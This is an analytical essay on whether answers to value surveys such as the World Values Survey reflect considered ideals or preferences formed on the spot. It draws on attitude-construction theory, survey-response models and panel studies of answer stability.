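# Do value surveys reveal considered ideals or preferences constructed in the moment?

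## What value surveys measure and why reflection matters

A value survey asks samples of people, often in many countries, what they care about, so that researchers can compare their answers. The best known, the World Values Survey, has run since 1981 and shows wide gaps between countries on matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. It is less clear whether the answers are views people would keep after thinking hard, unexamined habits, or preferences made up on the spot because an interviewer wanted a number. Anyone who uses the gaps to judge how deeply humanity disagrees about what is good has to take a position on this question.

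### From an answer to a country score

In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, interviewers showed people a card with a scale from 1 to 10 and read out nineteen actions, including avoiding a fare on public transport, divorce, abortion and political violence. Respondents had to say whether each action "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Only the ends of the scale were labelled, with 1 as "never justifiable" and 10 as "always justifiable". The instructions told interviewers to read the text exactly as written and not to clarify it, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether "divorce" meant, for example, leaving a violent husband or a dull one.

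To turn these numbers into a country score, an analyst weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population, then either averages them or counts the people on one side of a cut-off. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". On divorce, that gives 5% in Nigeria, 38% in the United States and 79% in Sweden. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) instead groups answers from 1 to 4. A person who gives homosexuality a 4 therefore counts as undecided under the King's College rule but as disapproving under Our World in Data's. Our World in Data's *Is terrorism justifiable as a political, ideological, or religious mean?* (2025) gives each country's average rather than using a cut-off.

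IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of survey data, lists the raw counts for Jordan's answers on political violence in 2018. Of 1,203 people, 1,040 answered 1, another 120 answered between 2 and 4, only six answered 8 or higher, and eight did not know. The unweighted average is 1.3. Under the King's College rule, 0.5% find political violence justifiable, and under the 1-to-4 rule, 96% find it never or rarely so. The choice of rule hardly matters here because nearly everyone agrees, but it matters a good deal where people split. An average of 5.5 could come from a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, or from one where everybody answers 5 or 6.

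Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, designed his Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure values indirectly. Respondents read or hear a short description of a stranger, for instance "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and say how much this person is like them, choosing from six options that range from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Nobody tells them that the subject is values. The German social science institute GESIS explains that researchers infer respondents' values from the people they see as similar to themselves.

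In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter he wrote in 2003, Schwartz (2023) recommended that the European Social Survey use 21 such portraits. Two portraits measure each of nine basic values, such as tradition, power and self-direction. Three measure universalism, which includes tolerance, social justice and care for nature.

Some people see themselves in nearly every portrait and others in very few, and Schwartz wants to remove that difference from the scores. One way is to subtract each person's average over all 21 portraits from their score on each value. Suppose that "very much like me" counts as 6, that Anna averages 5 over all the portraits and scores 5 on tradition, and that Boris averages 3 and scores 4 on tradition. Anna has the higher raw score, but after the correction she is at 0 and Boris is at +1, because tradition ranks higher among the things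 he cares about. Averaging the corrected scores for a country shows its people's priorities, but not whether they care more overall than people elsewhere.

### Attitudes, preferences and values

These questions measure different things. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy or practice. Someone who gives divorce a 1 expresses an unfavourable attitude to it. A preference puts one option ahead of another. In a World Values Survey question about international organisations, for example, respondents choose a point between "being effective" and "being democratic". A value is a general goal or standard, such as equality or tradition, that a person treats as a guide across situations. Someone who holds tradition as a value will use it to make decisions about weddings, raising children and perhaps how to vote.

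In everyday speech, and in the name of the World Values Survey, "values" covers all of these. This report uses "survey-measured value" as a neutral term for whatever researchers take a person's answer to a value question, or score on a value scale, to show. A survey-measured value may or may not correspond to a value in the stricter sense.

Schwartz thinks it risky to infer values from attitudes, because several values can lie behind the same attitude. A person may reject divorce out of respect for tradition, or out of worry for divorced women who have no income of their own. Schwartz's own examples come from a short index by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey. The index classifies people by the goals they choose for their country, as "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, or "postmaterialists", who put freedom and self-expression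 first. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues (1999), who replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with creating more jobs and found that the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs goal yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices goal does when inflation is high. People's basic goals in life probably don't follow the inflation rate so closely.

Another goal in the index, giving people more say in government decisions, is meant to be a postmaterialist choice. In most of the samples Schwartz examined, it was associated with self-direction and universalism. In Israel, its strongest supporters stressed conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz suspects that they were angry at a government they felt ignored them and whose policies they hated.

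Schwartz was recommending his own scale in that chapter, which is a reason to read his criticism of the alternatives with some care. Researchers who use attitude questions can also answer that criticism by pooling many of them, which dilutes the quirks of any single question. *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy*, for example, uses an index that combines twelve World Values Survey items into one score from 0 to 1, with components for voice, autonomy, choice and equality. Schwartz grants that a large number of attitude questions from many areas of life might reveal an underlying pattern, but adds that there may be no such pattern.

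### Who answers, and what the designers claim

The World Values Survey says it covers almost 120 societies with nearly 95% of the world's population. The Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, which runs the American part of the survey, gives figures of over 120 countries and almost 90%, and says the eighth wave began in January 2024. The survey aims for a representative sample of adults in each country. Its rules, as WVS Indonesia describes them, require coverage of at least 95% of a country's population, and interviewers usually question people face to face in their homes. In the fifth wave, most countries had to complete at least 1,200 interviews, according to IHSN.

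Interviewers introduce the project as a study of "what people value in life". Its researchers mainly want to know how values change and how they affect societies, for instance through birth rates or the prospects of democracy. For that purpose, an unexamined habit is as useful to measure as a considered conviction, since both can affect how many children people have.

Schwartz claims to measure values, which he describes as deeply rooted, abstract motivations. He derives his ten values from the needs of individuals, the demands of cooperation and what groups need to survive. Much of the early evidence came from schoolteachers and university students in 67 countries, who answered an older and more abstract questionnaire. The European Social Survey has since given the portraits to representative samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in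 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a longer version, which divides the ten values into nineteen, on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. It measured fifteen of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of groups.

Schwartz cites evidence about behavior to answer the worry that people merely pay lip service to values. Among Israeli students, for example, 47 who had chosen economics and related subjects scored 3.54 on power, against 2.66 for 36 who had chosen the humanities. In South Africa, people who valued hedonism drank somewhat more, though the correlation was only 0.12. Scores are also somewhat stable over time. Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory*, found correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 between scores a year apart on four broad groups of values, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept exactly the same relative position.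 So people's answers are related to how they live. But this doesn't show that they would endorse those values on reflection, since someone can pursue status for decades and regret it whenever they think about it.

This gap came up in trial interviews for a recent revision of the scale. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, describe interviews with 21 people in Germany, including refugees from Ukraine. Several participants felt that war and displacement had changed them, and asked whether to answer as their pre-war or current selves. The team added the word "now" to the introduction. This is a sensible choice for a survey, and it means the score describes how people see themselves at the time of the interview.

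A considered ideal, by contrast, is a view of what is good that a person would endorse after informed and careful reflection. This definition leaves open exactly what counts as "informed" and "careful". Asked whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (another World Values Survey item), a man might agree at once because everyone he grew up with would. After watching his sister give up her job to nurse their father, he might decide that children have a duty to make sure their parents get good care, but not to provide it themselves.

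His first answer was sincere, and a survey would have recorded it correctly. In the World Values Survey, the question just before the nineteen actions is whether people often have trouble deciding which moral rules are the right ones. Those who completely agree still rate all nineteen actions, and their ratings count as much toward the country score as those of people who have never had a doubt.

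### From survey answers to a claim about the future

It is tempting to move from country scores to a conclusion about what humanity as a whole would want. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. Answers to value questions differ between countries.
2. These differences in answers reflect differences in what people value.
3. The differences in values would survive informed and careful reflection.
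4. The differences that survive are large enough to matter if one actor's values shaped the future.

The surveys are good evidence that answers differ. In a simple random sample of 1,200 people, chance produces an error of about three percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap between 5% and 79%. The differences may also be growing. *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that country averages moved apart on 27 of 40 World Values Survey items.

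To show that the differences reflect values, we need to know whether people give the same answers a few months later, whether small changes in wording change their answers, and whether a scale works the same way in Lagos as in Stockholm. Part of the gap on divorce may instead come from how divorce affects people in each place, or from what they are willing to tell an interviewer.

Testing whether values survive reflection requires studies that give people information, time and opposing arguments, along with some philosophical work on which disagreements rest on mistakes. Historical change is suggestive evidence at most. King's College London found that the share of people in Britain who consider homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022. Within the pre-war generation it rose from 7% to 44%, so the arrival of younger, more liberal people cannot explain the whole increase.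 Some of the older people may have thought the matter through and others may have just followed everyone else, but we can't tell from the percentages how many did each. Reflection could also lead people who now agree to disagree, since two people who both call theft unjustifiable may do so for reasons that lead to very different ideals.

Data can only partly settle whether the remaining differences are large enough to matter, because the answer also depends on what the ideals require. People can often live together when they want different lives for themselves, but they cannot all get what they want when they disagree about how everyone should live. Survey scores provide little information about this, so we must rely largely on arguments about which ideals can coexist and what is lost when one prevails.

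For most of history that question had little practical importance, because no ruler could impose one set of values on the whole world and make it last. Advanced AI might change this. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and scientists, a small group controlling them would need far fewer people's cooperation and might be able to direct the long-term future. The result could be a one-actor future, meaning a long-term future shaped mainly by the values of a single person or group. How much everyone else would lose depends in part on how much that actor's ideals differ from their own.

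## Three accounts of what a survey answer reports

To compare a 1 on divorce from a respondent in Lagos with a 9 from one in Stockholm, we need some idea of how people choose their number. They may recall an evaluation they already hold, infer one from a few basic values, or construct one from whatever comes to mind.

### Retrieval, inference and construction

When an interviewer asks whether divorce can be justified, a woman who spent two years getting out of a bad marriage only has to report a view she formed long ago. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) defends this retrieval account. It treats an attitude as a piece of knowledge, an association in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. When the association is strong, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as the person encounters the thing.

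On the inference account, people who have no ready answer work one out from their more general values. A man who has never thought about whether the government may read people's emails without telling them might say no because he cares a great deal about freedom. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff arranged researchers' views of such cases along a range. At one end, which he called articulated values, people have a ready answer to anything a researcher might ask, and the difficulty is asking clearly. At the other end, which he called basic values, people have settled views only on the most familiar questions and must derive the rest from a few general values. Between the two, people have stable but incomplete views that they can build on to answer a new question.

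*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) later summarized the basic-values position by saying that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must build specific preferences from more basic values. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2005) divides the work into four parts. Someone has to specify the question, and the respondent has to understand its terms, derive a value for it from more general ones, and express that value publicly. World Values Survey respondents do some of the specifying themselves, so two people with identical basic values can give different answers because they imagine a divorce in different circumstances, or because one uses 5 to mean "sometimes" and the other uses it to mean "I'd rather not say".

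On the construction account, people may have no particular value already formed when a survey asks for one. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe as an "article of faith" researchers' belief that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can bring out. When people don't know what they want, their values are "labile", or easily changed, and the questioning itself can shape what they express. A confusing question adds random error, while a hint at the "correct" answer shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. People with only vague feelings can also give unduly extreme answers on a scale that seems to presuppose clear opinions.

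Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, lists some of the ways people build a preference rather than read it off a "master list". They start from a salient number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, ignore what the options have in common, or add a new feature that supports the option they are leaning towards. Someone choosing between two jobs might ignore the commute because it is the same for both, decide that salary matters most, and then remember that the better-paid job also has a nicer canteen.

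He also repeats a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to describe views of value. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". The first two assume that there is something to call, and differ only over how accurately they see it. Inference doesn't appear in the joke, perhaps because it falls awkwardly between these views, since people infer a new, specific preference from values they already hold.

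On all three accounts, people have something in memory before the interview. It may be a finished judgment, a few general values, or a loose collection of reasons and associations that support different answers. The less finished it is, the more the answer depends on what happens during the interview.

### A model of answering from the top of the head

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) turned the construction account into a model simple enough to calculate with. Its basic unit is the consideration, a reason for favouring one side of an issue. For example, someone answering a question on defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon, and that consideration may decide her answer.

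The model assumes that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. It also assumes that which of these come to mind is partly a matter of chance, though people are more likely to think of those they have recently had in mind. Finally, it assumes that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. In a quick interview on a topic they rarely think about, only one may come to mind.

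Suppose Maria has ten considerations about banning cars from her city centre, and seven of them favour the ban. If she answers from one consideration drawn at random, she has a 70% chance of saying yes. A few months later, an interviewer asks her again, and she draws again from the same ten. The probability that she goes from yes to no is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability that she goes from no to yes is also 0.21, so she has a 42% chance of changing her answer.

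If p is the chance of a yes, the chance of a changed answer is 2p(1 − p). That chance is zero when all of someone's considerations point the same way and peaks at 50% when they are evenly divided. With the 80–20 split in Zaller and Feldman's illustration, it is 32%.

If Maria thinks a little longer, she might draw three considerations and go with the majority. The arithmetic is simpler if she can draw the same one more than once. All three favour the ban with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so she now says yes 78% of the time. She changes her answer 2 × 0.784 × 0.216, or 34%, of the time. With five draws, she says yes 84% of the time and changes her answer 27% of the time. If she weighed all ten considerations equally every time, she would always say yes.

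Recent events can change how likely Maria is to say yes without changing her mind. Suppose she has just read about a shopkeeper who fears losing customers, which makes one of her three opposing considerations three times as likely to come up. Her chance of saying yes on a single draw falls from 7 in 10 to 7 in 12, or 58%, although she knew about the shopkeepers all along.

The model also affects how we should read a country score. If a thousand people all answer as Maria does, from one consideration, about 70% will favour the ban in both surveys, even though some 420 will have changed their answers. A country with 700 firm supporters and 300 firm opponents would get the same score, although nobody would change their answer. This is why Zaller and Feldman recommend reading a poll as a balance of considerations rather than a count of people's "true attitudes".

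Hurried answers can hide part of a difference between countries. Suppose that everyone in a second country has only four considerations out of ten in favour. If each person draws one consideration, the countries score 70% and 40%. If each person draws three, they score 78% and 35%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 43. This calculation assumes that thinking longer only means searching the same stock of considerations more thoroughly. Careful reflection would also lead people to discard some of them, for instance because they turn out to be false.

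To test the model, Zaller and Feldman used interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom answered again in June. The questions concerned job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Some respondents answered first and then described what had gone through their minds. Others had to say what each part of the question brought to mind before answering. Of those who talked first, about 75% showed some ambivalence, compared with 36% to 48% of those who talked afterwards.

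One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview, but a respondent who sounds sure may simply have thought of only one side. This pattern was common. Mixed remarks within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer, but mixed remarks across both interviews did. Among people who answered first and whose remarks in both months all pointed one way, 87% to 96% gave the same answer twice, depending on the question. Among those whose remarks were evenly split, only 50% to 59% did, although there were at most eleven such people per question.

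The prediction that people who stop to think would call up more considerations, and so give steadier answers, failed. On aid to black Americans, the correlation between the least informed respondents' May and June answers was 0.53 for those who talked before answering and 0.79 for those who answered first. But the answer-first group could decline more easily, and 38% of its less informed members did, compared with 4% in the other group, so those who remained may have been steadier to begin with. Even so, extra thought may do something other than enlarge the sample of considerations, such as bringing up reasons that are easy to put into words and crowding out feelings that aren't.

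### Stable answers and reflective answers

It is tempting to put considered ideals on one side and preferences constructed in the moment on the other. But this mixes up two questions: whether a person would give the same answer again, and whether informed and careful thought lies behind it. People can combine the two in any way:

| | Would probably give the same answer next year | Might well give a different answer next year |
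|---|---|---|
| **Has not examined the matter** | A man calls homosexuality "never justifiable" in every interview. Everyone he grew up with thinks so, and he has never asked himself why. | A woman has no idea whether international organisations should be effective or democratic. She picks a 4, and could as easily have picked a 7. |
| **Has thought about it carefully** | A nurse has looked after dying patients and read the arguments on both sides. She gives euthanasia an 8 every time. | A doctor has read as much as the nurse and finds the two sides almost equally strong. Each time he works through them, he may come down differently. |

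The man's answer would do very well by the usual standards of survey research because he always repeats it. But it might change within a week if his daughter told him she was gay. Some of the most stable answers may concern value truisms, which are values so widely shared that people rarely question them and have few reasons ready to defend them.

A newly constructed judgment can also be a careful one. Suppose a hospital asks a retired accountant to join a committee that decides who should get scarce donor kidneys. She starts with no view, spends a month listening to surgeons, patients and donors' families, changes her mind twice, and ends up favouring a rule that gives some priority to people who have waited longest. Although she formed this view only after being asked, it is much closer to a considered ideal than the man's.

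Slovic leaves room for such cases. He quotes a proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that researchers who ask people to value the environment should work like architects who build "a defensible expression of value", not archaeologists who dig up what is already there. On medical decisions, he says that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people reached them thoughtfully. So two patients in the same position could reflect well and still choose different treatments.

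A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems, accepts that some variation comes from people giving legitimate considerations different weight in different contexts. Zaller and Feldman similarly think that unstable opinions can be authentic. That seems right about the teacher, who probably meant both answers. But an answer can be authentic without being considered. To give a considered answer, the teacher would have had to think about the failing schools and the bloated government together and decide how much each mattered.

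### Why asking again cannot settle the matter

Repeating a question is not enough to find out whether people retrieve their answers or construct them. Peter, unlike Maria, has a firm, stored opinion in favour of banning cars, but three times in ten he mishears the question or loses concentration and says no. He therefore says yes 70% of the time and changes his answer 42% of the time, exactly like Maria when she answers from one consideration. Asking each of them a hundred times would only give more precise estimates of the same two numbers.

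Steady answers are no more help. If all ten of Maria's considerations favoured the ban, she would always say yes, as would a more attentive Peter. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, who trace much of the instability to randomness inherent in people, call stored dispositions and judgments formed when needed "observationally equivalent". Schwarz and Bohner (2001) describe how researchers have taken the same changeable answers either as measurement error around a stable attitude or as evidence that respondents construct a judgment on the spot. (This is Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist and a leading defender of the construction account, and not the Shalom Schwartz who designed the value portraits.)

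Other kinds of evidence can do better, although none is decisive. One is what people were thinking as they answered. If Peter retrieves a verdict he reached years ago, his thoughts while answering needn't match it. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park made this argument to explain why some experiments find no correlation between people's thoughts and their answers. Zaller and Feldman found a correlation of about 0.70 when people described their thoughts after answering and about 0.40 when they described them before. They attribute most of the difference to coding errors, but people may also have made up reasons to fit the answer they had just given. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites experiments in which people explained choices they had never made. The lower figure avoids that problem, but describing their thoughts first may have changed people's answers, so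 I put less weight on it than I otherwise would.

Researchers can also test how quickly evaluations come to mind. They can show people the word "divorce" briefly, then time how quickly they sort the next word as good or bad. If people sort negative words faster after seeing "divorce", an evaluation of divorce has come to mind before anyone asked for it. Fazio draws on research like this to argue that people hold at least some attitudes in memory and activate them automatically. Schwarz replies in *Attitude Research* that construction can explain the same findings without any enduring predisposition, since people might also build a simple evaluation very quickly. But if someone builds the same evaluation in every setting, that differs little in practice from having stored it.

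Researchers can also test whether a strong attitude lies behind an answer. Miller and Peterson, in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, define a strong attitude as one that is stable, resists change, affects how people process information and guides what they do. If Peter hears good arguments against the ban, still supports it, and then defends it at a council meeting, his answer probably reflected more than the considerations that happened to come to mind when he was asked.

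The inference account makes a more specific prediction. If the man who objected to the government reading emails inferred his answer from the value he places on freedom, he should soften when he learns that officials need a judge's permission, but not when he learns that a popular singer supports the policy. If he is constructing his answer from whatever stands out at the moment, the singer's support might sway him too.

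Finally, researchers can ask for the same preference in two equivalent ways. Someone with a stored ranking should give the same order both times, a requirement known as procedure invariance, but experiments have found many cases in which people don't. Noise in people's answers makes these failures harder to interpret. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares direct choices between options with the values people put on them. If preferences are stable and the noise is identical in both tasks, an option must win equally often in each. If the noise can differ, stable preferences are compatible with some gap between the tasks. A failed test therefore counts against the combination of stable preferences and a particular assumption about noise, so someone defending stable preferences can reject the assumption instead.

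### Where each account fits best

The case for retrieval is strongest on familiar matters that people have had reason to settle, such as their religion or whether to stay married. Someone who has prayed every day for forty years probably doesn't have to work out whether religion is important to her. Zaller and Feldman accept that some people, including many political activists, have wholly consistent considerations, and that answers are steadier on issues close to everyday life. They also accept that people may keep a running evaluation of a politician and retrieve it later, though they knew of no evidence that people do this for policies.

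Zaller later qualified his position in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, where he defends the core of the sampling model but says his 1992 book on it understates the force of opinions that political elites cannot easily shape. He adds that citizens may be unable to articulate such opinions when a survey prompts them. People can thus have firm commitments that hardly show up in their answers, so it is risky to infer from a shaky answer that they have none.

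The inference account fits best when a question is new but one value clearly bears on it, as with the emails. People can't store a verdict on every policy, yet their answers to unfamiliar questions are hardly random. Lechner and colleagues also found year-to-year stability in broad groups of values, which suggests that people have something fairly durable to reason from.

The account works less well when values conflict. Zaller and Feldman describe a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about guaranteed incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Even an accurate list of his values would not have shown how much equality was worth to him when it also helped people he considered lazy, because he had no settled view on that.

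The case for construction is strongest for such trade-offs and for complex and unfamiliar choices. Slovic's examples include careers, surgical treatments and environments. Most people have never had to decide how much money a slightly cleaner river is worth to them, so they are unlikely to have a figure ready. In *Attitude Construction*, Schwarz argues that construction may also be useful, because evaluation serves action and must therefore be sensitive to the present situation. For example, a person who loves dogs should not rely on that general evaluation when a dog is growling at her.

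This suggests caution in inferring concrete disagreements from abstract value scores. People in Nigeria and Sweden may both be able to report from memory that freedom and family matter a great deal to them. It is harder to say how much family stability to give up for an unhappy spouse's freedom, and many respondents may first work out an answer when an interviewer asks about divorce. Others will have lived through a divorce or learned a rule about it in church as children. The proportions of these groups may well differ between countries, so the same score could reflect a conviction formed through hard experience in one country, an unquestioned rule in another, and a first guess in a third.

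## What changing answers show about the people who give them

If people work out many of their answers during the interview, some of them should answer differently when asked the same question again, and some do. This is called response instability when nothing relevant has changed between the two interviews. Jenke and King put the usual rate at about 25% for questions with two options, and find no sign that it has fallen in three-quarters of a century. Researchers have argued about the cause since the 1960s, and it matters a good deal for value surveys. A person whose answer about divorce changes may have no view, and so no ideal for an interviewer to record, or may have a view but have misread the card.

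### Nonattitudes or bad questions

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, trace the argument to the American political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse reported that many people's answers to policy questions changed so much between interviews that a large part of the public seemed to have no meaningful views on those policies. He called such answers nonattitudes. Someone who has never thought about foreign aid may pick an option to be polite, then pick a different one two years later.

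Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a man firmly believes that the government should train unemployed people but shouldn't hire them. If an interviewer asks whether the government should guarantee everyone a job, he could reasonably say yes one year and no the next. When Achen corrected for this kind of error statistically, most people's attitudes looked stable.

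In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder defended the same view with a simpler method, averaging people's answers to many questions on one broad subject so that the errors would tend to cancel out. Freeder and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 economic questions that Americans answered in 1992 and again in 1996. Among the best-informed fifth, the correlation between the two years rose from 0.49 for a single question to 0.86 for the average of all 25. Among the least-informed fifth, it rose from 0.22 to 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, these averages imply that about 17% of the best-informed group and 33% of the least-informed group switched to the other side of their group's average, compared with 50% by pure chance.

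The trouble is that averaging cancels out every kind of randomness, including the kind that comes from having no settled view. Suppose Tom answers each of the 25 questions from whatever comes to mind and has a 70% chance of giving the left-wing answer each time. Between two interviews, he will change ten or eleven of his answers. Yet his total will almost always lie between 13 and 22 left-wing answers, so the scale shows a man who leans steadily to the left. Freeder and colleagues put the point in an equation:

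y = ŷ + u + v + pw

Here y is the attitude that researchers measure, and ŷ is the person's true attitude. The error that comes from the question is u, and v is the randomness in which considerations come to mind. The last term adds more randomness, w, for people who don't know where the parties stand on the issue (p is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else). A longer scale can shrink all of these errors, so a stable average doesn't show that the errors came from the questions. Statistical corrections like Achen's don't show this either when they count all random movement as measurement error.

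Tom does lean left, and someone who wants to predict his vote should probably use the average of his answers. But he may not have a view on any of the 25 policies. The same caution applies to indexes that pool a dozen value questions into one score.

### Knowing which positions go together

Researchers had long hoped to settle the dispute by comparing people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. Ambiguous questions should confuse both groups, while missing opinions should be more common among the uninformed. The results were mixed. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation on a scale of four economic questions was 0.57 for the least-informed fifth and 0.67 for the best-informed fifth, a small difference.

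Freeder and colleagues measured whether people knew "what goes with what", Converse's phrase for which positions belong to the left and which to the right, because they thought general political knowledge was the wrong thing to measure. Respondents passed the test on an issue if they placed the more left-wing party or candidate to the left of the other in both interviews. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation was 0.88 among people who passed on all four issues and 0.36 among those who passed on none. Across six American and British panels, the averages were 0.82 and 0.34. By the bell-curve calculation, those averages correspond to 19% and 39% of people changing sides.

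Adding more questions to the scale barely helped the people who had failed on every issue. If they had held firm views that ambiguous questions obscured, averaging their answers over more questions should have revealed those views. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the questions were the main problem.

To check whether attentive respondents are simply more likely both to know the parties' positions and to give stable answers, Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues. They found that the same person's answers were more stable on the issues where she knew those positions. But on most issues, people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it still changed their answers a great deal. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

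They don't claim to know whether the opinion or the party comes first. A voter who cares about guns may choose her party for its position on them. Her neighbour may have joined the party over abortion and then picked up its view on guns. Both will give the same answer every time, but the neighbour's answer might well change if the party changed its position.

The 20% to 40% figure comes mainly from questions about taxes, jobs, health insurance and similar issues, so applying it directly to the World Values Survey would be a mistake. On abortion, women's rights, marijuana and busing to desegregate schools, even people who disagreed with their party tended to give stable answers. The survey's questions about divorce and homosexuality are probably more like these than like questions about health insurance.

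### Passing changes and lasting ones

Two interviews can't show whether someone who changed her answer also changed her mind, but a third can help. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

They compared two accounts of how people change. On the first, which they call active updating, people revise their views and keep the revision until something else moves them. Their most recent answer is then the best guide to their next one. On the second, which they call settled dispositions, people have a lasting tendency to answer in a certain way and depart from it only temporarily. In that case, an answer from four years ago is as good a guide as one from two years ago. Kiley and Vaisey combined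 the two accounts in one equation:

predicted third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

The number β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α is a constant. The number φ sets the relative weight of the earlier answers. It is 0.5 if all changes are temporary and rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common. For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183 items, there was no evidence of lasting change.

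A survey asked 2,259 people in three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their second answer in the third interview, because the temporary answer was as likely to be the first as the second. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This estimate is probably too low, because if some people really changed their minds, fewer than 257 changes were temporary and fewer than 129 people would have repeated their answer by chance. Allowing for that gives about 37 lasting changes, still under 2% of the sample.

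Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most items fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change, and that the share never exceeded 5%. Most Americans' views on gender, race and the family seem to have settled before they turned 18, the minimum age for taking part. Views on gay rights were an exception, with lasting change on all six items during years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of gay marriage. Lasting change in views on whether divorce laws are too lenient became more common with age, perhaps because older people were more likely to have seen a divorce up close.

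People with settled dispositions can still give inconsistent answers. Someone whose chance of saying yes stays at 60% throughout her adult life, for example, will often contradict herself. People answered questions about abortion quite consistently, but their answers about racial stereotypes were so erratic that Kiley and Vaisey doubt those questions are worth asking repeatedly.

The method can also miss some changes. Random error pulls φ towards 0.5, which can hide some lasting ones, and α absorbs any shift that moves everyone equally. Four years is also a short time. The findings support the claim that few adults change their minds about such matters within a few years, but a person's values could still be very different at 70 than at 30.

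### The same question twice in one survey

Most panels leave months or years between interviews, so people may have good reasons to change their answers. If researchers ask again sooner, people may remember their earlier answers. Some people also drop out, and those who stay may give steadier answers than those who leave. Jenke and King avoid most of these problems by asking the same question twice within a single survey.

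Their standard question asks respondents to choose between two invented candidates described by features such as age and race. After three more such comparisons, respondents see the first one again. They seem not to notice. When Katherine Clayton and colleagues used this design with 9,472 people, none mentioned seeing a repeated question.

Across 53 surveys over three years, an average of 23.0% of respondents chose a different candidate when asked again moments later. For comparison, Jenke and King estimate that between 11% and 33% of voters in a 1948 study in Elmira, New York, changed their reported choice within a month. The range allows for people who dropped out of the study.

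Jenke and King then tried to eliminate the instability. First, they rewrote four questions from a 2008 American election survey to remove known faults, such as asking about two things at once. Two of the new versions gave slightly more stable answers and two gave slightly less stable ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Better wording might not help because a loaded word can shift people's answers without making them less stable. Putting the word "baby" into a question about abortion, for example, may push many people towards the pro-life answer, but it pushes them the same way both times they are asked. Jenke and King did raise instability with bad wording, but only by asking things like "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

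Next, Jenke and King tested whether people switch because the preceding question has put different considerations in their minds. They gave some respondents the same leading question before both versions of the comparison, for instance one suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. This should have steadied the answers, but across five such experiments it made almost no difference. The result is evidence against the preceding question being a major cause of switching. It is weaker evidence against the considerations model, because other considerations can still come to mind by chance after a reminder about age. Jenke and King accept that answering from whatever is salient may contribute to the instability.

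Jenke and King's explanation is that people are inherently somewhat random, which they call "intrinsic human stochasticity". To test it, they told people which option was probably better. In the first experiment, respondents learned only that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and then voted for four different offices. Picking A every time gave them the best chance of choosing well, but 45% mixed their choices. In later experiments, the researchers made B the better candidate, changed the odds, or first checked that people had understood the instructions. Across all eight experiments, an average of 50.5% of respondents chose in a way that they classify as stochastic.

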